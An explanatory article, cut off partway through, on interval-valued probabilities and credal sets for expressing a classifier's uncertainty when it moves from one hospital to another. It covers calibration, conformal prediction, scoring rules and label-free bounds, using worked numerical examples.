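# Interval-valued probabilities for a model's uncertainty under distribution shift

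## What are interval-valued probabilities and distribution shift?

An interval-valued probability gives a lower and an upper probability for an event instead of a single number. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of rain between 20% and 45% rather than at 30%. Philosophers and statisticians developed such ranges for cases where the evidence seems too weak to justify a single number. In machine learning, they are relevant to distribution shift, which occurs when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

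Suppose hospital A trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on its own patients' records. Hospital B then installs the classifier, which outputs a disease probability of 0.2 for one of B's patients. Hospital A is the source, the environment that supplied the training and calibration data. Hospital B is the target, the environment where doctors now use the model. A more cautious output for the same patient might be "between 0.1 and 0.4". The width of this interval, the upper probability minus the lower, is 0.3. An interval from 0 to 1 is vacuous. It fits any patient and any disease, so it carries no information.

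### Sets of distributions and their bounds

Behind a range there usually stands a credal set, a set of probability distributions that all count as possible. Suppose that three distributions are compatible with everything hospital B knows, and that they put the probability of disease at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The lower probability of an event A is the minimum of P(A) over the set and the upper probability is the maximum, here 0.1 and 0.4. (For sets without a smallest or largest value, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the infimum and supremum, the limits that the values approach.)

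A simple rule ties the bounds together. Every distribution in the set obeys P(A) = 1 − P(not-A), so P(A) is largest exactly where P(not-A) is smallest. Hence:

upper P(A) = 1 − lower P(not-A)

In the example, the probability of no disease is 0.9, 0.8 or 0.6. The lowest value, 0.6, is the lower probability of no disease, and subtracting it from 1 gives the upper probability of disease, 0.4. The lower probabilities of disease and no disease, 0.1 and 0.6, add up to 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is the width of the interval for disease, which would always be zero with a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this gap as the degree to which the evidence supports neither the event nor its negation.

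Most researchers take credal sets to be closed and convex. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, so the three values above become the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.4. However, averaging distributions can introduce dependence that none of them had. Suppose two symptoms are independent under each of two distributions, with each symptom having probability 1/3 under the first and 2/3 under the second. The even average of the distributions gives probability 5/18 to both symptoms occurring together. Each symptom has probability 1/2 under that average, so independence would require 1/4.

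A range for a probability is different from a prediction interval or a set of labels, though people often confuse them. A prediction interval is for a numerical outcome, such as "this patient will stay between three and nine days", and the actual stay falls inside or outside it. A label set lists the diagnoses that remain possible, such as both "disease" and "no disease", and the true diagnosis is on the list or it isn't. The range from 0.1 to 0.4 should contain a probability, which can't be observed from a single patient. The patient either has the disease (1) or doesn't (0), and both values lie outside the range. This makes a range harder to calibrate than a single number. Coverage is how often a reported range or set contains what it should contain, so "90% coverage" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what is covered.

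### The case for ranges, and the Bayesian reply

The argument for ranges rests on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation in the outcome. For example, knowing more about a fair coin doesn't tell us how the next toss will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a position paper in favour of credal sets and related tools, illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a deck of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52 if the deck is complete and standard, but an unknown deck may have jokers, duplicates or missing cards, and each observation reduces the uncertainty about what it contains.

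In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes denied that every argument has a numerical probability and held that some pairs of probabilities cannot even be ranked, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts. He also distinguished the balance of evidence from its weight. A new fact can raise or lower a probability, but it adds weight either way. From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi modelled rational belief by convex sets of distributions. He argued that declining to name a number may express "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one, rather than confusion. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) built a full statistical theory on such sets and did much to make "imprecise probability" the usual name.

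A single probability can hide how much evidence supports it. Someone who has seen a hundred tosses of a coin, about half of them heads, has good grounds for giving heads a probability of 0.5. For an untossed coin of unknown bias, symmetry also suggests 0.5. A credal set distinguishes the two cases, because it contains only 0.5 for the tested coin but every value from 0 to 1 for the untossed one. Similarly, a model can give 0.2 both to a patient who resembles thousands at hospital A and to a patient unlike any of them. The philosopher Mark Kaplan called insisting on a single number in such cases "false precision".

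Another argument for interval-valued probabilities comes from how people bet on Daniel Ellsberg's urn (1961), which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences for someone who maximises expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. If the probability of blue is instead a range from 0 to 2/3, both choices can be explained as a preference for known odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some later experiments suggest this pattern is rarer than people usually suppose.

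A Bayesian represents belief by one distribution, updates it on evidence, and can express doubt about a probability within that distribution by putting weights on the candidate values. If 0.1 and 0.2 each get weight 0.4, and 0.4 gets weight 0.2, the average is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.2, which is the classifier's own number, and the spread of the weights expresses the doubt about it. The difference between an untested coin and a well-tested one also affects learning. If every bias is equally likely at the start, one head raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. After 150 heads in 300 tosses, the probability is 1/2 again, but one more head raises it only to about 0.502. Philosophers call this stability resiliency.

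Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that the charge of arbitrariness made against precise probabilities also applies to ranges. She borrows a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and the question is how probable it is that the next item will be toothpaste. If the evidence cannot single out one number, Carr argues, it cannot single out the range from 0.2 to 0.8 over the range from 0.2 to 0.80001 either. She proposes keeping precise probabilities and being uncertain about which of them one ought to have. Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, also defends precise probabilities, against James Joyce's view that imprecise probabilities are "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

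Defenders of ranges have a partial answer to the weights. If a decision-maker averages the weights into 0.2 and acts on the average, they treat the tested and untested coins alike, and Ellsberg's choices still count as irrational. A rule that lets the spread of the weights influence decisions would explain those choices, but it departs from orthodox Bayesian theory as much as credal sets do. Credal sets also have problems, since they can widen on new evidence or stay vacuous whatever the evidence.

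Hospital A's records can support a distribution over what the classifier has failed to learn about hospital A, but they contain no information on how hospital B differs. For the patient at hospital B, any weights on B's possible populations would therefore be an assumption. A range requires assuming less because it needs only limits, but Carr's objection that somebody has to choose those limits still applies.

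### How a target can differ from its source

Hospitals differ in disease prevalence, referral patterns, treatment, coding, scanners and laboratory assays, so a model trained at one hospital can perform worse at another. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls this loss of performance "an expected consequence of dataset shift" (another name for distribution shift). How much of the model remains valid depends on what has changed.

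Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Hospital B might serve an older town than hospital A, while a 75-year-old with given blood values has the same risk at both hospitals. If the classifier learned that risk correctly, its estimate of 0.2 is still right at B. But if A saw few patients of that age, the classifier may have learned the risk badly.

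Under label shift, the labels change in frequency while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. For example, the disease may be more common around hospital B, while sick patients look just as they do at A. Even a model that is perfect at A then gives wrong probabilities at B, by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose that 10% of A's patients have the disease and that 0.2 is the correct probability for a particular patient at A. The patient's findings have raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. At a hospital where 20% have the disease, the same findings give odds of 0.25 × 2.25 = 0.5625, a probability of 0.36. Where 5% have it, the probability is 0.11. A doctor who knows only that B's prevalence is between 5% and 20% can therefore give a range of 0.11 to 0.36.

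Under joint shift, both the inputs and the relation between inputs and labels may change. Hospital B has an older population and also records the disease by a different criterion, so the same findings correspond to a different risk. Without further assumptions, the risk at A puts no limit on the risk at B. Moves between real hospitals tend to mix these cases. For example, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) includes a test on two chest X-ray collections that differ in scanner, prevalence and population at once.

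### Calibration and conformal prediction

A classifier that outputs a single probability of disease for each patient is calibrated if 20% of the patients it gives a probability of 0.2 have the disease, and likewise for every other value it outputs. In symbols, P(disease | output = p) = p. Calibration depends on the population as well as the classifier, so a classifier that is calibrated on one population may not be on another. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration, but a low ECE does not make a model useful, since a model that gives every patient the overall disease rate is perfectly calibrated even though it cannot distinguish between patients.

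Checking a model's predicted risks only on patients from its source can be misleading about how it will perform elsewhere. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model predicted a mean risk of 0.073 for internal test patients, whose observed risk was 0.156. For external patients, it predicted a mean of 0.241, while the observed risk was 0.148. Raising the model's predictions to correct the internal underestimate would therefore have increased its overestimate for external patients.

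Conformal prediction takes another route. It turns a model's scores into sets of outcomes with a chosen coverage, and its basic form is short:

1. Set aside labelled patients from hospital A on whom the classifier did not train.
2. Score how badly each patient's true diagnosis fits the output, for example as one minus the probability that the classifier gave it.
3. Sort the scores. For 90% coverage, take the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 patients that is the 90th smallest.
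4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score does not exceed the threshold.

For the patient with a disease probability of 0.2, "disease" scores 0.8 and "no disease" scores 0.2. Both stay on the list at a threshold of 0.85, but only "no disease" stays at 0.6.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the data carries no information, so that calibration and test cases are interchangeable. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the 99 others, so it falls in the first 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee concerns coverage of the true diagnosis on average over patients, and is not evidence that 0.2 is the right probability for any one of them. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes the guarantee as distribution-free, meaning that it needs no assumption about the shape of the data. It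 still requires exchangeability, and a patient from B is not generally exchangeable with patients from A. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), conformal coverage fell from near its target to between 0.21 and 0.25 when kidney-disease models moved from a population with 62.5% prevalence to one with 23.7%. Seven of the 24 inputs were also missing in the new data, so the figures illustrate a breakdown but do not estimate the usual loss of coverage.

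### How single probabilities fare under shift

Large comparisons of uncertainty methods under shift began with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained networks on images, text and advertising clicks, then tested them on increasingly altered data. For two of the image collections, they used 16 types of distortion at five strengths each. They call this covariate shift, a looser use than the definition above, since heavy blur can also change how much an image reveals about its label. They compared several methods, including temperature scaling and ensembles. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant T, fitted on held-out source data, before converting them into probabilities. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, ten in most of these tests.

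Every method's accuracy and uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. On the worst quarter of the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, ECE was at least 0.288 for a plain network, 0.180 after temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling did well near the source but fell behind as the shift grew. On the advertising data, it raised the median ECE to 0.113, from 0.097 for the plain network. Ensembles did best on most measures, though their median ECE of 0.100 on the advertising data was no better than the plain network's.

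Artificial distortions may not represent a change of hospital well, and later work has used natural shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks, using images such as chest X-rays, mammograms and tissue slides. Ensembles still improved calibration under shift. Classifiers built from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad data, were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. But on several datasets, the methods that reduced error under shift increased it on the source data, so a hospital that tuned for the target could get worse results in its own tests.

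The closest match to hospitals A and B is *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (November 2026). Zhang, Lam and colleagues trained two networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, from another hospital system. The chance that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Temperature scaling fitted on CheXpert barely changed ECE on MIMIC-CXR, but it raised the average confidence of wrong predictions in all four combinations of network and disease, in one case from 0.721 to 0.764. This happened because the networks had been underconfident on CheXpert, so the fitted T was below 1, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1, even when the prediction is wrong. The fit used only 202 images, and a larger sample might have given a different T. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports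 a related failure on general photographs, where corrections fitted on the source data left networks worse calibrated under severe shift than no correction did.

Good calibration at the source also doesn't help much in choosing a method for shifted data. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven calibration methods for medical image models by their ECE at the source and again on shifted data. Over 30 comparisons, the mean rank correlation was about −0.06, on a scale from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Each comparison is weak evidence because it covers only seven methods, but 17 of the 30 correlations were negative and none was significantly positive.

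## What would make a range of probabilities calibrated?

A single probability is calibrated if it matches the disease rate among the patients who receive it. This test does not apply directly to a range from 0.1 to 0.4, because disease rates of 15% and 35% both fit it. Researchers have proposed several replacements. One requires the range to contain each patient's true probability. Another requires that some choice of values inside the ranges be calibrated in the ordinary sense. A third uses only the number of patients who turn out to be sick. The same ranges can meet one criterion and fail another, and checking each one requires different data.

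### Containing the true probability

*A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution of the label for every input. This means that P(Y | X = x) ∈ S(x) for all x, where S(x) is the credal set for input x. The range from 0.1 to 0.4 is valid for the patient at hospital B if between 10% and 40% of B's patients with exactly the same recorded findings have the disease. Few models could meet this condition for every input, so a more practical measure is coverage of the true distribution, the share of cases in which the set contains it.

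Validity is hard to check because detailed patient records are rarely identical, so a hospital usually has only one label, sick or healthy, for each combination of findings. Every patient at one hospital could have a true probability of 0.2, while at another the findings make the disease certain for a fifth of patients and rule it out for the rest. If those two kinds of findings follow no visible pattern, both hospitals' records look alike, with one patient in five sick. Yet the range from 0.1 to 0.4 contains the true probability of every patient at the first hospital and of no patient at the second. No test on these labels can distinguish the hospitals unless it assumes that patients with similar findings have similar risks.

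The problem is smaller when each case has many labels. In *probly*, a paper presenting a software package for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) measure coverage on image collections that many people have labelled. One of them, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small photographs, each with about 51 labels from workers on an online marketplace. The researchers treat the share of votes for each class as the true distribution and check whether the credal set contains it.

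Vote shares are an imperfect substitute. With 51 votes, the standard error around a true probability of 0.2 is about 0.056, so a correct range from 0.18 to 0.22 would usually miss the observed share. A more basic problem in medicine is that votes measure opinion. If 10 out of 50 radiologists see disease in a scan, the share of patients with such scans who have it may not be 20%. Hofman and colleagues treat the annotators as part of the process that generates the labels. This makes sense for predicting what annotators will say, but hospital B wants to know who is sick.

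### A calibrated combination of the members

Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, proposed a weaker criterion for which one label per case is enough. They start from several classifiers, such as the members of an ensemble, and form the credal set of all their weighted averages:

p_λ(x) = λ₁p₁(x) + … + λ_M p_M(x)

The weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1, and the same weights apply to every patient. The set counts as calibrated if at least one choice of weights gives a calibrated classifier. To test this, the researchers first find out how much calibration error arises by chance:

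1. Draw random weights, and draw a random sample of held-out patients with replacement.
2. Give each sampled patient an artificial label drawn from the weighted classifier. For these labels, the classifier is calibrated by construction.
3. Compute its calibration error, and repeat the first two steps many times with new weights and samples.
4. Search for the weights with the smallest calibration error on the real labels. Reject the set if even this error is larger than, say, 95% of the chance errors.

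Using this test, Mortier and colleagues found that ensembles of deep networks are often not well calibrated.

However, fixed weights can make the criterion too strict. Suppose that half of hospital A's patients are young, with a risk of 0.1, and half are old, with a risk of 0.4. One model outputs 0.1 for the young and 0.2 for the old, and another outputs 0.3 and 0.4. Their ranges, 0.1 to 0.3 for the young and 0.2 to 0.4 for the old, contain the true risks. But every fixed weighting of the two models predicts a risk 0.1 higher for the old than for the young, while the real difference is 0.3. No fixed weighting is calibrated, so the models fail the criterion even though their ranges are valid.

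Jürgens and colleagues correct this by letting the weights depend on the patient. In the example, the first model can then get all the weight for the young and the second all the weight for the old, which gives the right risk for everyone. Under this definition, every valid set is calibrated. For their new test, they train a neural network on one set of cases to choose the weights, then apply the resampling procedure to the chosen combination on separate cases. In simulations with 400 test cases, the older test was generally too lenient, rejecting calibrated sets less often than its stated error rate allowed. The new test stayed closer to the stated rate but sometimes exceeded it.

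On real images, the test's results depended heavily on the measure of calibration error. Jürgens and colleagues tested six sets of ten predictions each on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Some sets came from deep ensembles, and others from networks that switch off random units so that repeated runs give different outputs. The test rejected all six sets when the error was based on Euclidean distance, but only two when it was based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For one ensemble, the p-value was 0.00 with the first measure and 1.00 with the second. Passing the test is also a poor guide to accuracy. On the simpler CIFAR-10, a set with 51% accuracy passed under both measures, while one with 90% accuracy failed under both.

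More seriously, a set can pass while being wrong about every patient. Take the two models above to a hospital B where the risks are reversed, 0.4 for the young and 0.1 for the old, again in equal numbers. Neither range now contains the true risk. But 0.25 lies in both ranges, so weights that vary between patients can give everyone 0.25. That is the overall disease rate at B, so the combined classifier is calibrated. Fixed weights would have exposed this error, so the freedom that rescues a valid set at A also lets through an invalid one at B. Jürgens and colleagues are explicit that calibration is necessary for validity but not sufficient, and they give an example of their own in which one set has several calibrated combinations. Their test can therefore provide evidence that a set is invalid, but passing it can't establish validity. (Venn–Abers predictors, which output two probabilities,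 come with a related guarantee that one of the two is calibrated when the data are exchangeable.)

### Counting events

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that there are no true probabilities to discover, because every probability is the output of some method of prediction. His criterion for ranges accordingly refers only to forecasts and outcomes. For a given set of cases, with yᵢ = 1 if event i occurs and 0 if it doesn't, the forecasts are calibrated if:

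sum of lower probabilities ≤ sum of yᵢ ≤ sum of upper probabilities

A hundred forecasts of 0.2 to 0.4 are calibrated if between 20 and 40 of the events occur. If the forecasts are for a disease and each sick patient needs ten days of treatment, a hospital can plan for 200 to 400 days without knowing which patients will need them. Höltgen extends this argument to utility, a number for how good or bad each outcome is. He states that the lower probabilities give the lower limit on total utility, which is right when the event is the better outcome, such as a recovery. When the event is the worse outcome, such as a disease, the lower probabilities give the upper limit instead.

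The count can come out right by accident, however. Suppose fifty patients get a range of 0.8 to 0.9 and all turn out healthy, while another fifty get 0.1 to 0.2 and all turn out sick:

| Patients | Range for each | Sick patients allowed | Sick patients observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 40 to 45 | 0 |
| Other 50 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 to 10 | 50 |
| All 100 | – | 45 to 55 | 50 |

The forecasts could hardly be worse, but they pass when all hundred patients are taken together. Checking the two groups separately reveals how bad they are.

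The choice of groups therefore matters a great deal. Höltgen groups cases with the same utilities, because within such a group it makes no difference which of the events occur. Another common choice is to group cases by forecast. Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, treat grouping as one of the main design choices behind any calibration score. When the risks at hospital B are reversed, grouping by forecast reveals the error that the combination test missed. The range predicts that 10 to 30 out of 100 young patients will be sick, but about 40 will be.

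Yet the groups can't become ever smaller, since a single patient's outcome is either 0 or 1 and always falls outside a range such as 0.1 to 0.4. Even in groups of moderate size, a valid range can fail by chance. Suppose a hundred patients each have a true probability of 0.2 of falling sick, and the model gives them all a range of 0.2 to 0.4. The range is valid for each patient, but in about 46% of such groups fewer than 20 will fall sick, which puts the group's rate below the range. A practical check has to allow for chance, and the allowance should shrink as groups grow. Höltgen suggests something similar for single probabilities, which can be turned into ranges by adding and subtracting a margin that shrinks as the number of cases grows.

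### Width and efficiency

A vacuous range passes every one of these checks, because it contains the true probability whatever that is, contains a calibrated combination, and allows any number of events. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes a similar problem in updating sets of probabilities. The obvious extension of calibration from single distributions to sets is a very weak requirement, and the paper defines a stronger one called sharp calibration.

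The simplest remedy is to report how wide the ranges are alongside how often they are right. The usual measure is efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − average width

If every patient gets a range from 0.1 to 0.4, the efficiency is 0.7. Efficiency is 0 if every range is vacuous, running from 0 to 1, and 1 if every forecast is a single number. Neither coverage nor efficiency means much alone, since vacuous ranges have perfect coverage and single numbers have perfect efficiency. Hofman and colleagues compare credal methods on both measures and find, as expected, that higher coverage requires larger sets. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates its method on both.

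If one method has 95% coverage and an efficiency of 0.5, and another has 85% and 0.7, which is better depends on how harmful it is to miss the true probability and how much a doctor gains from a narrower range. Efficiency is also an average, so it can hide how a method distributes width among patients. Giving everyone a range of width 0.3 results in an efficiency of 0.7, and so does giving half the patients a single number and the other half a range of width 0.6. The second pattern would be more useful at hospital B if the wide ranges went to patients unlike those at A, but dangerous if they went to patients like those at A.

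### Strictly proper scoring rules

Forecasters have long used scoring rules to summarise the overall quality of single-probability forecasts in one number. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if a forecaster can minimise the expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), such rules were first used to summarise how well weather forecasts performed, and economists also use them to find out what people believe. Machine learning researchers use them to train classifiers.

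The best-known example is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected penalty for reporting p is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the reported probability, and the first is zero only when p = q. A forecaster who believes 0.2 therefore expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 0.2, but 0.17 for reporting 0.3 and 0.20 for reporting 0. The average Brier score also splits into a part for miscalibration and a part for how well the forecasts separate events from non-events, so better calibration improves the score if the separation stays the same.

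Simple extensions of the Brier score to ranges give forecasters a reason to misreport their uncertainty. If the penalty depends only on the end of the range nearer to the outcome, the vacuous range, 0 to 1, never incurs a penalty, so everyone should report it. Another option is to average the Brier scores of the two ends. A range of 0.1 to 0.4 then gets a penalty of 0.585 if the patient is sick and 0.085 if the patient is healthy. Reporting only the midpoint, 0.25, gets 0.5625 or 0.0625. The midpoint's penalty is 0.0225 lower in both cases, so a forecaster who believes the range should report the midpoint instead.

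### Why no such rule exists for ranges

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no score for ranges can be strictly proper. They call a score strictly proper if an honest report does at least as well in expectation as any other report under every probability the forecaster considers possible, and better under at least one. They also prove that a score meeting only the first condition would have to be the same for all forecasts.

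For a single event, most of the argument fits in a few lines. Compare the range from 0.1 to 0.4 with the vacuous range:

1. A forecaster who believes the range from 0.1 to 0.4 must do at least as well by reporting it as by reporting the vacuous range, under every probability from 0.1 to 0.4.
2. A forecaster who believes the vacuous range must do at least as well by reporting that, under every probability from 0 to 1. This includes those from 0.1 to 0.4.
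3. Between 0.1 and 0.4, the two reports must therefore have equal expected penalties.
4. The expected penalty of a report is a straight line in the probability of the event. Two lines that agree between 0.1 and 0.4 agree everywhere, so the two reports get the same penalty whether or not the event occurs.

The same reasoning applies to any other range, so all of them score the same as the vacuous range.

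Earlier impossibility results use somewhat different definitions. In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed that no continuous, real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. According to Singh and colleagues, such scores must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones, as the midpoint did above. The result doesn't rule out scores that aren't single numbers. For example, some lexicographic scores, which compare forecasts on one quantity first and use another only to break ties, are strictly proper for forecasters who follow particular cautious decision rules.

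In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem to argue that James Joyce, whom Elga opposed, can't keep defending imprecise probabilities while also holding that the rationality of beliefs depends on their accuracy, meaning how close they are to the truth. Singh and colleagues summarise a related 2017 result by Miriam Schoenfield as showing that any continuous rule for ranges either becomes degenerate or fails to calibrate in natural decision contexts.

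The theorems do little to weaken the case for ranges at hospital B, because that case rested on the lack of evidence about B and the theorems provide none. They rule out a universal score that rewards a model for reporting exactly the right width, as the Brier score rewards it for reporting the right probability. Anyone who wants a score for ranges has to give up some desired property of the score or add an assumption.

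Jason Konek has taken the second course. In *IP Scoring Rules*, Konek (2019) called for a research programme on accuracy scores for imprecise probabilities and introduced scores that depend on a weight between the best and the worst expected result. In *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, Konek (2023) describes a penalty that averages two kinds of error in judgements about which bets are desirable. Roughly, a range that is narrow and wrong commits the forecaster to false judgements, while a range that is too wide misses true ones. The penalty captures the trade-off between coverage and efficiency well, but someone still has to decide how much each error counts, so Carr's objection that somebody has to choose the limits of a range also applies, in a similar form, to the score.

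### When scoring and calibration disagree

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, generalise scoring rules and calibration to ranges of probabilities. They define both relative to a decision problem and a model of the data. They found that scoring and calibration serve aligned goals for single probabilities but do not always do so for ranges.

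For example, suppose a decision-maker has to turn a range into a single number, is scored on that number with the Brier penalty, and prepares for the worst probability in the range. (Singh and colleagues note that Fröhlich and Williamson's framework assumes this kind of pessimism.) With a range of 0.1 to 0.4, the worst case is 0.4, because that is where even a perfectly informed forecaster would expect the largest penalty, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The best choice is to state 0.4. The ranges from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.3 to 0.4 lead to the same choice, so all three ranges get the same score whatever happens, even though their calibration can differ. If 15 out of 100 patients turn out to be sick, the ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0 to 0.4 pass Höltgen's count, while the range from 0.3 to 0.4 fails it.

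A common approach to distribution shift is to train a model for the worst case over several groups or environments, and Fröhlich and Williamson connect their theory to this approach. A good worst-case score does not show that the model's ranges are calibrated, so a hospital would need to check both.

### Randomising the decision rule

Singh and colleagues attribute the impossibility to the forecaster's indecision. A forecaster with a range of beliefs may expect one report to do better than another under some probabilities and worse under others, and so has no basis for choosing between the reports. They propose that the decision-maker who will use the forecast announce an aggregation rule, which combines the expected results under the different probabilities into one figure, for example by averaging them or taking the worst. The forecaster then receives a fixed fee plus a share of whatever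 the decision-maker gains from acting on the report.

This still isn't enough when the decision-maker uses one known rule. Suppose the decision-maker always averages the two ends of the range. The ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.2 to 0.3 both average to 0.25, so they lead to the same action and the same payment. A forecaster who believes one of these ranges does equally well by reporting either. Singh and colleagues prove that payments of this kind are not strictly proper for ranges under any single rule that never reverses a ranking on which all the probabilities in the set agree.

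Their solution is to randomise the decision rule. The decision-maker announces in advance only how likely each rule is, then draws one after receiving the report. In the simplest version, the rule is a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker acts on the probability λ × lower + (1 − λ) × upper. The forecaster doesn't know λ when making the report, and a range that happens to give the right probability for one weight will give the wrong probability for others.

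Suppose that all weights are equally likely, that the Brier score measures the decision-maker's loss, and that the forecaster believes the range from 0.1 to 0.4. The expected loss from each report, over and above that of an honest one, is then:

| Report | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 (honest) | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.0033 |
| 0.25 alone | 0.0075 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.1033 |

Only the honest report avoids an extra loss for every weight, so the rule is strictly proper. In this case, exaggerating and hiding the uncertainty both increase the loss, but hiding it does so by much less.

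The result depends on several assumptions. Every weight must have some chance of being drawn, or a forecaster could exploit the gaps. The forecaster must share in the decision-maker's gains and evaluate their own prospects with the rule that the decision-maker draws. The proof doesn't cover a forecaster who is pessimistic about their own payment whatever the decision-maker's rule. The decision must also have enough options for different probabilities to have different best actions. Stating a number under the Brier score meets this condition, but a doctor's choice between treating and not treating does not. If treatment is worthwhile above 0.5, the ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.2 to 0.3 both lead to no treatment under every weight, so no payment based on that decision can distinguish them.

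Singh and colleagues leave applying the score to machine learning for future work. In a survey of related research, *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest work on scoring credal sets as mainly theoretical, without a fully operational protocol. An honest forecast can also be miscalibrated. A forecaster could sincerely report a range of 0.1 to 0.4 for patients at hospital B when their actual disease rate is 60%. The mistake would show up in the payments only after hospital B had confirmed its patients' diagnoses.

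## Can the right width be found without labels from deployment?

Hospital B has its patients' ages, scans and blood values on file from the first day, but confirmed diagnoses come later or never. The files show how B's patients differ from A's. Using them to work out how wide the ranges at B need to be also requires assumptions about the missing diagnoses.

### A bound from unfamiliar patients

Suppose that a share u of B's patients have findings that never occurred in the training data. B might treat children, for example, while A treated only adults. Let r be the disease rate among the rest. The unfamiliar patients could all be healthy or all be sick, so B's overall disease rate lies between:

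(1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u

With u = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the range is 0.08 to 0.28. Its width is u, whatever the value of r. Hospital B can count its unfamiliar patients without any diagnoses. More data from hospital A won't narrow the range unless A starts to see such patients.

The bound assumes that the familiar 80% of patients have the same risks as similar patients at A. B has no diagnoses, so it must estimate r from the risks at A. If those risks may have changed too, the overall rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The bound also applies only to the rate across the hospital. For a single patient, the same reasoning gives the risk learned at A if the patient is familiar, and a range of 0 to 1 otherwise. Someone also has to decide which patients count as familiar, because with enough recorded detail, no patient at B exactly matches one at A.

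### Two versions of hospital B

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that target inputs alone are not enough to find the right width under joint shift. They study sets of labels and require coverage of the true label within every class. At 90% coverage, the set must include "disease" for at least 90% of sick patients and "no disease" for at least 90% of healthy ones. Each class has its own conformal threshold. The smallest threshold that gives the required coverage for "disease" depends on the scores of B's sick patients, and B doesn't know which patients are sick.

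The proof compares two possible targets, here two versions of hospital B that use the numbers from the bound above. In both, 80% of patients are familiar, and one in ten of those is sick. None of the unfamiliar patients is sick in the mild version, and all of them are in the severe version. The classifier gives the unfamiliar patients lower disease probabilities than nearly all the familiar ones, so a threshold that works for the familiar patients leaves "disease" off the unfamiliar patients' lists.

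1. The two versions have the same source data and the same undiagnosed patients. A rule that uses nothing else must produce the same lists in both, or the same chances of each list if it randomises.
2. In the severe version, unfamiliar patients make up 0.2/0.28 of the sick, or about 71%. Even if the rule lists "disease" for every familiar patient, it reaches 90% coverage of the sick only by listing it for at least 86% of the unfamiliar ones.
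3. In the mild version, the rule still lists "disease" for 86% of the unfamiliar patients, and none of them has it. The lists are longer than necessary by at least 0.172 labels per patient on average.

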